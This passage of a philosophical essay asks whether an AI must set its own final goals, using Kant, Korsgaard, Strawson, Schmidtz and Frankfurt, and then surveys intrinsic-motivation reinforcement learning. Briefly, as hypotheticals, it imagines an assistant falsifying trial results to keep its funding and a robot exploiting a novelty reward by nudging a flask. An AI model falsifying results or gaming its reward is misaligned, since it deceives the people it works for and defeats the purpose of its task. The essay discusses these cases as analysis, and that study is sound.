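Kant returned to the setting of ends in his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), in the part translated as *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*. He says there that the power to set an end is "the characteristic of humanity" and distinguishes people from animals (6:392). The end can be almost anything, such as learning the piano, breeding pigeons or ruining a rival. Kant also says that self-control makes a villain far more dangerous (4:394), so he did not think that skill in choosing and pursuing ends made anyone good.

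Autonomy is more demanding than setting ends. Kant defines it at 4:440 as the property by which the will "is a law to itself". He calls the principle on which someone acts a maxim. An autonomous agent acts only on maxims that it could also will as laws for everyone, so it can't adopt any rule it likes. Suppose the malaria assistant considers falsifying a trial result to keep its funding. Its maxim is to falsify results whenever this helps the research. If every laboratory did the same, nobody would believe trial results, and falsifying them would no longer bring in funding. The assistant therefore can't consistently want to act on its maxim and want everyone else to act on it too.

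The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, in which a person's will takes its rule from something the person happens to want. Kant's example at 4:441 is a person who avoids lying to keep a good reputation. That person would have no reason to be honest if a lie were certain to stay secret.

An editor's note in a modern edition of the *Groundwork* uses Kant's terms to distinguish the two capacities. "Humanity" is the capacity to set ends, find means to them and organise them into a happy life, while "personality" is the capacity to give ourselves moral laws and be accountable for following them. Writers on AI often treat the two as one. Totschnig, for example, defines full autonomy as deciding one's own final goals or principles. An assistant that stopped working on the vaccine and turned to pigeons instead would show that it can set an end, but not that it can give itself a law.

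The passage at 6:392 also mentions the power to carry out "all sorts of possible ends", which is close to what Legg and Hutter measure. Kant says people have a duty to develop this power, partly because they can't know which ends they will later adopt. He thus distinguishes versatility from setting ends, though he values it for the sake of beings who set them.

Chaly (2021) questions the popular reading that the capacity to set ends sums up what Kant meant by humanity. In *Kant's Menschheit and Its Interpretations*, he finds four meanings of the word in Kant's writings, including the human species as a whole. He also worries that the popular reading has trouble accounting for infants, members of traditional societies and people who would rather be spontaneous than plan their lives. If he is right, Kant is a poor authority for the claim that choosing ends is what makes a mind human.

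### Why nobody can give another agent an end

Kant's argument about coercion is the one that best supports critics of alignment. A government can force a factory owner to put guards on his machines, but it can't force him to care about his workers. Kant says at 6:381 that others can compel me to act in ways that serve their ends, but "I can have no end except of my own making". He considers it a contradiction for me to have an end I didn't adopt, because that would be an act of freedom that was not free. *The Concept and Necessity of an End in Ethics* (Trampota 2013) explains that Kant separates the freedom to choose ends from the freedom to act on them. Other people can interfere with what I do without changing what I am trying to achieve.

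On this view, a goal installed in an AI is not yet the AI's own end. The charity can make the assistant work towards a vaccine, but until the assistant adopts that goal, the vaccine is the charity's end and the assistant is a means to it. Kant denies that anyone can have a duty to perfect another person (6:386), because a person's perfection consists in setting his own ends according to his own idea of duty, and nobody else can do that for him. By this reasoning, even engineers who installed only admirable goals would not have given the AI an end of its own.

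This is a better argument than the one that treats installed goals as unchangeable, because it applies even if the assistant could abandon the vaccine goal. But it still allows the assistant to adopt that goal as its own. In *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason*, Reath counts affirming an existing interest as setting an end, and he thinks people fall into their ends more often than they choose them from scratch. A woman who joins the family firm because her parents expect it may later realise that she loves the work. Similarly, the assistant might examine the goal it was given and make it its own. It would then have set itself an end that is also the one the charity wanted.

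Kant's treatment of happiness suggests the same conclusion. At 6:386 he says that everyone inevitably wants to be happy, because of an impulse of nature. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nobody has an end without making it an end. He could say that nature supplies the wish and the person then adopts it as an end, but training might supply an AI with a wish in the same way.

Reath reports another solution from the Kant scholar Jens Timmermann, who holds that inclination determines all our ends except the moral ones, and that reason only works out how to achieve them. On this view, we set our nonmoral ends freely only in the sense that we can reject any of them on moral grounds. Reath isn't persuaded, mainly because Kant elsewhere describes culture as developing an aptitude for choosing ends in general. But if Timmermann is right, an assistant with an installed vaccine goal that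 it could give up whenever morality required would resemble a human being quite closely.

A Kantian would say that an assistant that couldn't adopt any goal would have no ends, and so would lack something Kant thought every rational being has. This supports only the definitional reading of the argument about AI.

### What the moral law asks of an autonomous agent

Herman (2007), explaining Kant's theory of obligatory ends, says that a free will has its own standard for choosing, which is the moral law. Herman admits that this is unsettling, since it is hard to see why anyone should need morality to choose at all. On this account, a free will is neither "merely executive", carrying out the goals it is given, nor "fully elective", able to choose any goals it likes. Arguments about AI often assume that a system must be one or the other.

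Kant meant this law for all rational beings, not only humans. He says so of the command not to lie (4:389), and Chaly notes that he compared humans with hypothetical rational beings of other kinds as early as 1755. An autonomous AI would therefore be bound by the same law as its makers. It would have to treat every person as an end and never merely as a means (4:429), and to adopt two ends, its own perfection and the happiness of others (6:385). Bostrom's paper-clip machine, which turns people into raw material, would violate the law that an autonomous will gives itself.

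A Kantian would also disagree with Deutsch about what demonstrates freedom. Deutsch imagines an AGI that declines to play chess. In a footnote, Kant imagines a man who is determined to have some pleasure no matter what, but gives it up at once, though very reluctantly, when he realises that it would mean neglecting his sick father. Kant thinks the man proves his freedom "in the highest degree" because he can't resist duty. A Kantian would therefore want to know why the AGI declined to play before taking its refusal as proof of freedom.

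The moral law gives the charity only limited reassurance, because agents who recognise it may still break it. Kant speaks of duty only in connection with beings who can be tempted, and at 4:439 he contrasts them with a "holy" will that follows the law by its nature. An autonomous AI might, like us, lack a holy will. Morality would also require it to refuse some instructions, such as an order to falsify trial results, so it would not always be aligned with its employer.

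The law would not require the assistant to make vaccines, either. Kant says the duty to promote other people's happiness leaves room to decide how, and how much, to help. According to Reath, scholars broadly agree that Kant thought reason requires no particular final ends apart from moral ones. An autonomous assistant could therefore share our moral constraints and still prefer to study medieval music, provided it also did something for other people.

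All this depends on showing that the moral law binds every rational agent. Kant says at 4:440 that analysing the concepts involved can't prove this, and he leaves the attempt to the last part of the book. Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, has offered her own arguments for it. In *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, Kahn replies that two of her main arguments don't establish this, though he doesn't claim that every such approach must fail. Häggström would count Kant's position as a version of the "Moral Realism Tall Order", which he doubts.

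### Whether goal-pursuit can stand alone

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that the instrumental principle, which requires agents to take the means to their ends, can't be the only requirement of practical reason. She argues that unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to any end. Her argument casts doubt on an assumption behind most of the debate over whether general AI must set goals as well as pursue them, which is that pursuing goals is possible without setting them.

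Her reasoning depends on what would count as breaking the principle. Suppose the parasitologist says she wants to finish a grant application by Friday, then spends the week watching films. If her end is whatever she is most moved to do, then her end was to watch films, and she took effective means to it. Nobody could break the principle if ends worked that way, so it couldn't guide anyone. To say that she went wrong, we have to say that she was committed to the application even while ignoring it.

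Reath quotes Korsgaard's view that willing an end "gives it a normative status for you". On this view, the parasitologist's decision gave her a reason to write the application. But that reason would hardly constrain her if she could cancel it just by changing her mind. Korsgaard concludes that an agent must be able to regard some ends as ones it ought to have.

If this is right, a chess program doesn't follow the instrumental principle at all. When it plays a bad move, it fails to do what its programmers wanted, but it doesn't fail to do anything it had committed itself to. Reasoning about means, in Korsgaard's sense, would then require a commitment to ends. This is less than Deutsch wants, because the ends an agent must commit itself to might be the ones morality prescribes.

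Followers of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume reject this picture. As Reath describes their view, desire and psychology supply our final ends. Reason can help us see what an end involves and which of our desires is stronger, but it has no standard for judging one final end more rational than another. On this view, human beings are in much the same position as the malaria assistant, because neither could reason their way to a final end from nothing.

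A Humean can also deny that Korsgaard's principle exists. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay argues that a genuine norm of this kind must be one that agents can reasonably be expected to follow and are able to violate. He finds that some interpretations of the instrumental norm meet one condition and some meet the other, but none meets both. If there is no such norm, a theory of required ends has nothing to support. On this view, the parasitologist wanted to watch films more than she wanted the grant, and on Friday she was sorry. Other philosophers accept the norm but think it holds without a theory of required ends, so that she was inconsistent whether or not the grant was worth applying for.

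Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that choosing an end is more than having a desire. But he points out that people can very cleverly pursue ends they think are bad. A man may believe that revenge is petty and still plan it with great care. If so, an agent can pursue an end well without approving of it, and the assistant could search brilliantly for a vaccine without any opinion on whether people ought to want one. Korsgaard's argument is about what an agent is required to do. A system might reliably take the means to its goal without being required to, so it doesn't follow from her argument that a system limited to goal-pursuit would perform badly.

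### Machines that follow moral rules

Researchers in machine ethics, who study how machines might make moral decisions, took an interest in Kant partly because he stated morality as a rule that a computer might be able to apply. In *Deontological Machine Ethics*, Powers considers a program that would check the maxim behind a proposed action for consistency and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. He warns that the check may forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The assistant's policy of falsifying results whenever it helps would fail the check, but a policy of falsifying the result for sample 417 on the ninth of March might pass, because people would still trust trial results if everyone told only that one lie. Programmers could add rules about how to describe an action, but they would then be making much of the moral judgement themselves.

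Kant says at 4:390 that a morally good action must be done for the sake of the law and not merely conform to it, so even a program that always reached the right answer would not satisfy him. Some machine ethicists conclude that a machine built to obey moral rules can't be a Kantian moral agent, because it gets its law from its programmers and its will is therefore heteronomous. Its makers also want it never to do wrong, whereas a free agent could. Building a machine that was both rational and free would raise another objection, that the machine would be a person in Kant's sense and making it to serve as a tool would treat it merely as a means. Other writers deny that engineers would break Kant's law by creating such a machine.

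Human actions have causes too, so we can't settle the question by pointing out that programmers caused the machine's behaviour. Kant accepts that we can explain an action only by tracing it to a cause, and that we can't think of the will as free when we do so. He calls freedom incomprehensible, and says that people can never be certain they acted purely from duty, even once. If we can't establish this about ourselves, we can hardly expect to test a machine for it.

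A more useful test would be how the assistant responds to bad rules. If it would follow any rule the charity gave it, even a cruel one, it is only obedient. But if it would reject a rule after working out that not everyone could follow it, it is doing at least part of what Kant asked, even if it learned to do so in training.

Recent writers mostly require less than Kantian autonomy. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) describe it as a very advanced form of autonomy that requires some kind of consciousness, and leave it out of their model of artificial agents. They ask instead whether a system's actions are authentic, meaning that the actions reflect what that individual system has experienced and learned. They contrast such a system with a self-driving laboratory, in which an AI system forms hypotheses, designs experiments for robots to carry out,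 and uses the results to form new hypotheses. The laboratory can run for a long time without human feedback, but people still prescribe what it does.

Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want machines to reason about which ends are good as well as how to achieve them. They are responding to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who proposes that AI systems should pursue human objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. This uncertainty gives a system a reason to ask before it acts and to let people switch it off. Wright and Sparks think this improves on giving machines fixed objectives, but point out that people sometimes want things that aren't good. In their view, a machine that efficiently pursued pointless ends wouldn't really be intelligent, even if people had asked for those ends.

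This sounds like Deutsch, but Wright and Sparks have a different purpose. They want machines to evaluate ends because they think nobody can solve the alignment problem otherwise. They don't ask for Kantian autonomy, which requires a freedom they think machines may never have. The charity might still find such an assistant inconvenient. It could tell the charity that clean water would save more children than a vaccine, and it would be working as Wright and Sparks intend even if the charity disagreed.

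## By what standard a final goal could be chosen

The assistant needs a standard for comparing clean water with a vaccine before it can tell the charity that clean water is the better goal. Suppose it counts the children's lives that each would save. The charity could ask why it judges by lives saved. If the assistant chose that standard for no reason, the choice was arbitrary. If it had a reason, the reason depends on something else it already valued, perhaps reducing suffering, and the charity can ask about that as well. If it never chose the standard, at least one of its ends came from somewhere other than its own choice.

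People run into the same regress when they try to justify their own ends. This is awkward for the argument that a general intelligence must choose its final goals, because it rests on the assumption that people choose theirs.

### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, uses the regress to argue that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. He says that when people act for reasons, what they do depends on what they are like mentally. To be truly responsible for their actions, they would therefore have to be responsible for what they are like mentally, which means they must have consciously chosen to be that way. But they could choose this only if they already had some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals. To be responsible for P1, they must have chosen it by some earlier principles, P2, and so on. True responsibility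 would require them to complete an infinite series of choices, which is impossible.

In practice the series stops at heredity and early experience. Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he says that the changes they want to make, and their success in making them, depend on what heredity and experience have already made of them. A random event in a woman's brain might also change her values, but she would be no more the author of the new values than of the old ones.

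Strawson means a very demanding kind of responsibility, one that would make it at least intelligible to send someone to hell for ever. Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the idea that such responsibility requires people to have created themselves. The question about final goals depends instead on Strawson's premise that anyone who chooses for a reason must already value something, which is very hard to deny. Kant, whom Strawson quotes, insisted that a man must make himself into whatever he is to become morally, but didn't explain what reason the man could have for his first choice.

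People can still choose some of their ends. A lawyer who becomes a gardener at forty has chosen to do so, even if she relied on values her parents gave her. Deutsch can also still say that every objective is open to criticism, provided the agent doesn't criticise them all at once. But the regress rules out an agent that chose all its ends. That leaves the question of how anyone could reason from unchosen ends to chosen ones.

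### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle said that we deliberate about means, not ends. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, the philosopher Aurel Kolnai took nearly the opposite view in 1962, holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends.

Millgram (2008) gives an example in *Specificationism* that makes this less surprising. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs on a transport system called Aramis. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and read the newspaper until the seat arrived there, with no changes or intermediate stops. A commuter stuck in traffic might well say, "Build it!", but Millgram's answer is "build what?", because the description was too thin for anyone to ask a supplier to bid on a part. Somebody had to finish deciding what the end was before the engineers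 could look for means.

Final goals such as living well are at least as vague as this, and the specificationism that Petersen relies on is about making them more specific. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats this as a kind of reasoning distinct from both deduction and the search for means. Deduction would need strict rules that cover every possible act, and the ends people start with are not such rules. A search for means would need a more definite end than people have at that stage. Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that people should specify an end in the way that best fits all their other ends, helped by a trained eye for which of those ends are at stake in the situation. He thinks that people can reason about their ultimate ends in the same way.

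Suppose the charity had told its assistant only to protect children from malaria, and that training had also left the assistant caring about honesty and scientific knowledge. It might aim for a vaccine as fast as possible, bed nets for every village, or a vaccine tested only on children whose parents understand the risks. The fastest vaccine would require hiding some risks from parents, which conflicts with honesty. Providing bed nets involves no dishonesty, but the assistant would learn nothing from it. The carefully tested vaccine fits all three concerns, so the assistant adopts it. Before, it might have seen the consent forms as a delay, but now it treats the parents' understanding as part of its goal.

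This method works only for an agent with several ends. Richardson (1994), in *Ends in deliberation*, describes ends as numerous and often in conflict, and says that some can regulate or override others, at least in certain contexts. Bostrom's paper-clip machine couldn't reason this way, because it has one precise end and no others to fit it to. The assistant can, but only by relying on concerns it already had. It also needs Richardson's trained eye, which a person gets from upbringing and practice and an AI would presumably get from training.

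### Kate chooses a career

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, considers someone who starts with even less. Kate is a teenager who badly wants to do something with her life but has no idea what. She decides that surgery would give her the career she is looking for and goes to medical school. She eventually comes to practise surgery for its own sake, so it is one of her final ends.

Schmidtz calls Kate's teenage goal of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek word for midwifery. It is an end that people achieve by coming to have other ends. Looking for a spouse and choosing a subject to study at university are other examples.

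Schmidtz argues that a person's reason for choosing an end can differ from her reason for pursuing it, so surgery need not be only a means for Kate even if she chose it in order to have a career. She achieved that teenage goal when she settled on surgery, and she still wants to be a surgeon. If she had instead become a surgeon for the prestige and then stopped caring about prestige, she would no longer have any reason to operate. Similarly, Schmidtz says he may have cultivated his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job, but he could easily go on wanting to write after he retires.

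Kate also needs a way to decide between surgery and, say, the jazz guitar. Her wish for a career can't settle the choice, since either would satisfy it. Schmidtz thinks she can ask how much each would give her to live for, and she can use other ends she never chose, such as the desire to be good at what she does. Kate loves the guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her a sense of competence. Surgery suits her talents and is difficult enough to absorb her without being overwhelming. Schmidtz admits that such considerations don't amount to a procedure. If they favor several careers equally, Kate can reasonably pick one and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car will eventually buy one of several good ones.

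Schmidtz gives three versions of his answer to why Kate should want something to live for. In the first, she simply wants it. In the second, having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and biology has already given her the goal of survival. In the third, survival is justified too, because she has to stay alive to practise surgery and do the other things she now lives for. The reasons now form a circle, so Schmidtz says there are "no loose ends". He compares the survival instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind.

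The circle may give the adult Kate a reason for each of her ends, but it couldn't have given her her first end. Schmidtz acknowledges that a person's ends may come to be thoroughly justified but "cannot start out that way". He also largely accepts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that people can't ask how they should live unless they already care about some things, adding only that those things need not stay fixed.

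The charity could start an AI assistant in the same way, by telling it to find a disease worth years of work and devote itself to fighting it, instead of asking for a malaria vaccine. The assistant might compare malaria, tuberculosis and river blindness, consider where its skills would be most useful, and settle on malaria. If it came to care about defeating malaria for its own sake, it would have set itself a final goal much as Kate did, starting from an end its makers installed. It would then be a counterexample to the premise that a system with installed goals cannot set its own final goals.

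Much depends on whether the assistant would come to care in this way. Schmidtz treats the separation between reasons for choosing and reasons for pursuing as a matter of human psychology. People grow attached to what they work at, gradually and often without noticing. A machine that scored every action by one fixed formula would not form such an attachment. It would stop working on malaria as soon as tuberculosis scored higher, so malaria would only ever be a subgoal. To follow Kate's example, an AI would need concerns that can change with what it does. A system that stopped learning before it chose might never form the attachment, however many years it spent on the disease.

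Schmidtz also says that people don't grow into choices others make for them as readily as into their own, and he doubts that forcing a chess grandmaster to give up chess would make him capable of deeper satisfaction. This somewhat supports Deutsch's prediction that forced purposes damage creativity. But the grandmaster, unlike the malaria assistant, already has a vocation to lose.

### What people start with

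Richardson's deliberator starts with vague and competing ends, and Kate starts with an instinct to survive and a wish to be good at something. Evolution supplied some of these ends. Schmidtz suggests that animals whose only instinct was to reproduce would have been bad at reproducing, so the successful ones also wanted food, sex and survival. These wants play roughly the same role as the reward that engineers give a learning machine. Upbringing adds other ends, and culture largely determines which careers and kinds of marriage people can choose from.

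Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, borrows a joke from the novelist Douglas Adams to show how odd desires can look from outside. Human beings enjoy dried leaves boiled in water, with milk squirted from a cow. Petersen thinks it would be no more arbitrary for a robot to be designed to love the smell of clean laundry. He says that what humans genuinely and rationally want depends largely on their design, and that the same would be true of the robot.

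If a general intelligence must have ends that come entirely from itself, then no human being is a general intelligence, and the argument against aligned AGI loses its only example of one. If it needs only the ability to adopt and revise ends in light of other ends it already has, engineers might build a system with that ability. A defender of the argument needs a requirement between these two that people meet even though they didn't choose their first ends, and that no system with installed goals could meet.

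### Endorsing what one was given

One candidate is whether the agent would endorse the goal on reflection. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguishes desires to do something (first-order) from desires to have certain desires (second-order). A drug addict may want the drug and also want not to act on that desire. If he takes it anyway, his will is not the will he wants. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", someone who has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on. Frankfurt thinks only beings who do care are persons.

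This resembles Reath's idea that people can set an end by affirming an interest they already have. The parasitologist may have got her fascination with parasites from her mother, but it is her own if she wants it to guide her life.

Frankfurt would call the assistant a wanton if it pursued the vaccine without caring which of its desires moved it. It could still be brilliant at the work, since he allows that a wanton can reason about how to get what it wants. If it did care, and was content to be moved by its desire for the vaccine, it would be in the same position as the parasitologist. So a mind that endorses its desires does differ from one that doesn't, but engineers could presumably build either kind.

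Endorsement also brings back the regress. The parasitologist approves of her fascination because she wants to lead a useful life, and she may never have chosen to want that. An AI's makers could install the approval along with the goal, by giving the assistant a desire for a vaccine and a second desire to be guided by the first. The assistant would then sincerely report that it had examined its purpose and was happy with it.

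### Diana's plan

Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* quotes a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele about a person whose maker plans everything, including his considered judgements. In a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a fertilised egg, or zygote, will bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, a healthy and self-controlled man who deliberates well and whose attitudes nobody has coerced. Thirty years later, Ernie concludes after careful thought that a certain action is best, and by carrying it out he brings about the event that Diana wanted.

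Mele builds the following argument on the story.

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. There is no significant difference, as far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

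Mele himself is undecided about the first premise. If it is true, endorsing one's desires on reflection is not enough for freedom, because Ernie could endorse his as wholeheartedly as anyone and Diana would have planned that too.

Fischer starts from an ordinary birth instead. John and Mary have Ernie after their contraception fails. Fischer thinks their intentions when they conceived him have no bearing on whether Ernie acts freely at thirty, and that this would be true even if they had wanted a child who would do exactly what Ernie later does. In another version, a random-number generator at a clinic picks which of two women will receive a zygote, and a robot implants it in Mary. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, keeping everything else the same, and can't see how this could affect Ernie's freedom. He calls this a stalemate, since people who think of Diana first will doubt that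 anyone is free, while people who think of John and Mary first will conclude that Ernie is.

*Physical Determinism, Zygote-Manipulation and Responsible Agency* argues that people's lack of control over their own zygotes undermines their responsibility only in exceptional conditions, such as those that allow their behaviour to be manipulated. Mickelson suggests that the real problem may be that Ernie didn't create himself. As in Strawson's regress, this problem would apply to everybody, whether or not the universe was deterministic.

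These philosophers are all arguing about freedom and responsibility, and the story gives no reason to think Ernie is less intelligent than other people. Mele stipulates that Ernie is well informed and deliberates reliably. He could choose a career as sensibly as Kate did, and be as good a surgeon. So the story can't support the claim that a mind with planned ends will perform worse. It might support a definition of general intelligence that required people to be the ultimate authors of their ends, but if Mele's second premise is true, that definition would also exclude everyone else in Ernie's universe.

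### Upbringing and programming

The designer's intentions don't separate programming from upbringing very well, because parents have intentions too. Some parents plan a child's religion and profession before the child is born. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, doubts that his own autonomy would suffer just because a god had designed him. Unlike parents, Diana can predict one action thirty years ahead, but engineers can't do that either, and their systems regularly surprise them.

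A better candidate is the difference between giving a new being its first ends and overwriting the ends of an existing one. Bales discusses another of Mele's cases, in which Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is an easy-going one who is thriving in her own way. The dean has Beth hypnotised so that she becomes just like Ann. They now have the same values, but only Ann seems autonomous. Petersen similarly condemns changing an existing person's desires against their will, but defends creating a robot that wants to do laundry from the start. This difference matters, but it doesn't separate people from machines. A cult can do to its members what the dean did to Beth, while a newly built assistant has no earlier values to overwrite. Retraining an assistant that already cared about something would be more like Beth's case, and Bales notes that machine learning might involve brainwashing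 if it changes a system's desires during training.

Mele also asks whether a person can get rid of a desire once they have it. As Bales interprets him, a creator compels a new being to have a desire, rather than merely causing it to, if the being can't in practice shed that desire. People may be unable to shed their desires for food and warmth, but they have many others they can drop. Bales is concerned with possible future AIs that matter morally and want only to serve. Such an AI would have no contrary desire that could lead it to change. Bales thinks that creating it would impair its autonomy, but that on Mele's account an AI could serve people to some extent and remain autonomous if it also had a range of desires it could give up.

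Bales prefers a different test, which is whether the creator respected the new being's agency or treated it as a tool. That may well be the right moral question, but it doesn't help decide what the being can do, since two identical assistants would have identical abilities even if only one had respectful makers.

The remaining difference is how many other concerns an agent can draw on when it questions an end. Parents can't give a child just one desire. Even in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state gives babies electric shocks to make them hate flowers, the babies already have likes and dislikes of their own. A child therefore grows up with many ends and can use some to criticise the others. Engineers could in principle build a system with a single end and no other concern to judge it by, and such a system could not do what Kate or Richardson's deliberator does. But they don't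 have to build it that way. An assistant that started with several concerns, and could give up any one of them for the sake of the rest, could revise its ends as people do.

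## Self-generated goals in reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers have built many agents that pick some of their own goals, mostly because they hoped such agents would learn more. Their experiments therefore test the competence reading, on which a system that can't set its own goals will do some things worse.

Most of these agents use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for picking actions, to increase the total

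r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts a little over a third as much. An engineer normally writes the reward function, the formula that turns events into rewards, and so decides what the agent will learn to do.

### Rewards for learning

An agent learns little from a reward that comes only at the end of a long task. If the malaria assistant got a reward only for a finished vaccine, it might run thousands of experiments without ever earning that reward. Engineers can help by adding intrinsic motivation, a reward computed from the agent's own learning or experience instead of from success at an outside task.

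One such reward is the agent's prediction error. The agent predicts the next state of its surroundings, ŝ, and compares it with the state s that it then observes:

reward = ‖s − ŝ‖²

When an agent's reward increases with its prediction error, the agent seeks out things it can't yet predict. But some things stay unpredictable however long it observes them, so it may get stuck watching a television that shows only static.

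Engineers can also reward novelty. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, a common formula is

reward = 1/√N(s)

An agent can be encouraged to explore with a reward for each state it visits, equal to one divided by the square root of the number of visits to that state. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This works well in a small maze. In a real laboratory, no two moments are exactly alike, so a robot could keep earning the full reward by nudging a flask along the bench a millimetre at a time. Engineers can treat similar states as the same, but then they have to decide which differences matter.

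Learning progress is a reward for getting better at something. If P(g) is the agent's chance of achieving goal g, then

progress on g = P(g) now − P(g) earlier

The robot makes no progress by watching static, and it soon makes none by nudging flasks because it has already learned how. An agent needs to know how much it will improve in future. Nobody can measure that in advance, so most systems use recent improvement instead, as Gaven, Carta and colleagues explain in *MAGELLAN* (2025). If an agent has so far failed at two goals, this measure can't distinguish one it is about to master from one it will never achieve.

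### Agents that pick their own goals

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish rewards for gaining knowledge, such as the first two above, from rewards for achieving goals the agent generated itself. They call an agent with the second kind of reward "autotelic", from the Greek words for self and end. An autotelic laboratory robot would repeat the following steps.

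1. It represents the goals it could pursue. Each goal has a compact description, such as "flask on the tray", and a reward function of its own, which might give 1 if the flask ends up on the tray and 0 if it doesn't.
2. It looks at the bench and picks a goal, using a part of the program called the sampler.
3. It pursues the goal, with a policy that takes account of both the goal and the state of the bench.
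4. It scores the attempt with that goal's reward function. If the flask ended up on the shelf, the robot can also reuse the attempt as an example of how to achieve "flask on the shelf".
5. It updates its policy so that it performs better, and its sampler so that it picks more useful goals. More advanced agents also revise their descriptions of goals and their tests for success.

Designers usually do most of the work of defining an agent's goals. They might list every position where a block could go, write the test for success, and leave the agent to pick from the list. Some systems do more of this themselves. IMAGINE (Colas et al., 2020) formed new goals by recombining words from goals it already knew, which improved its exploration. Other agents learn their own measures of success, for example by estimating how many steps separate one state from another.

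It isn't always clear whether an agent has picked its own goal. At the start of each round of training, the program Agent57 selects how much weight to give to intrinsic rewards and how much to the outside task. Its developers never described this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the selecting mechanism as part of the agent. Counting it this way changes only our description of the program. A critic of alignment who claims that such a system sets its own ends, while an ordinary one doesn't, must identify a difference that doesn't depend on where we draw the agent's boundary.

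### Picking goals by progress

Suppose the laboratory robot is practising three goals. Over the past week its success rate has risen from 0.95 to 0.96 at pipetting and from 0.30 to 0.50 at loading the centrifuge. It has never opened the locked cabinet, so its success rate there has stayed at 0. Its progress on the three goals is 0.01, 0.20 and 0.

If the sampler picks goals in proportion to progress, the robot will choose the centrifuge about 95% of the time (0.20/0.21), pipetting the other 5%, and the cabinet never. This is sensible, since the robot has little left to learn about pipetting and is making no progress on the cabinet.

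Suppose a week later the robot's success rate with the centrifuge has risen only to 0.52, while its success rate at pipetting has slipped to 0.90. Many systems ignore the sign of the change, so the agent returns to skills it is losing. The robot would now spend 75% of its time on pipetting. It would still ignore the cabinet, even if someone had left the key on the bench. Designers therefore usually make the agent pick some goals at random. If the robot had picked a fifth of its goals this way, it would have tried the cabinet on about 7% of its attempts in the first week and the centrifuge on 83%.

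The robot chose to practise with the centrifuge in the sense that nobody told it to, but a designer chose the rule that favours progress, and a different rule would have produced different goals. If the sampler had picked goals in proportion to how often the robot fails at them, the robot would have spent about 65% of its time on the cabinet. Although the robot can drop any of the three goals, it can't reject progress as a reason for choosing one.

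Schmidtz's Kate still valued surgery after she became good at it, but the robot loses interest in the centrifuge once it has mastered loading it, because it can make no more progress. The robot loaded the centrifuge only as a way to improve, and its designer gave it the goal of improving.

### Where rewards come from

Living things didn't choose their basic rewards either. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards evolution would give an animal that learns during its lifetime. They distinguished the animal's reward, which it learns to increase, from its fitness, which measures its evolutionary success. The best reward function produces the highest average fitness across the environments the animal might face, and it may reward things other than fitness.

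In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues simulated creatures that each lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. A creature's fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The corners differed from one life to the next, so each creature had to learn where the food and water were. The researchers compared 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned rewards to different combinations of hunger and thirst.

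Many of the reward functions produced fitter creatures than rewarding fitness alone did. The best one gave a reward of −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.05 for being both, so a hungry creature gained something from a drink even before it ate. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some creatures found drinking so rewarding that they didn't eat enough.

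The second experiment produced something like play. Food appeared only in closed boxes, and it escaped unless the creature ate it immediately after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of some 54,000 reward functions made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Creatures with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to get food when it arrived. Creatures with only fitness-based rewards had to start learning then.

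In the first half of such a creature's life, its reward function makes opening boxes rewarding in itself. But the search through 54,000 reward functions selected this one because opening boxes would later help the creature eat. In nature, evolution selects the reward function. In *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, Barto, Singh and Lewis conclude that no hard and fast features separate intrinsic rewards from extrinsic ones, and that rewards lie on a continuum.

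These experiments somewhat support the competence reading. A creature that valued only what counted as success did worse than one that also valued water or boxes for their own sake. By analogy, a malaria assistant that cared only about the vaccine might do worse than one that was also curious about parasites. But none of the creatures chose what to value. The charity could get the same advantage by giving the assistant curiosity along with its original goal, but not so much that it neglected the vaccine.

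### Choosing what to practise

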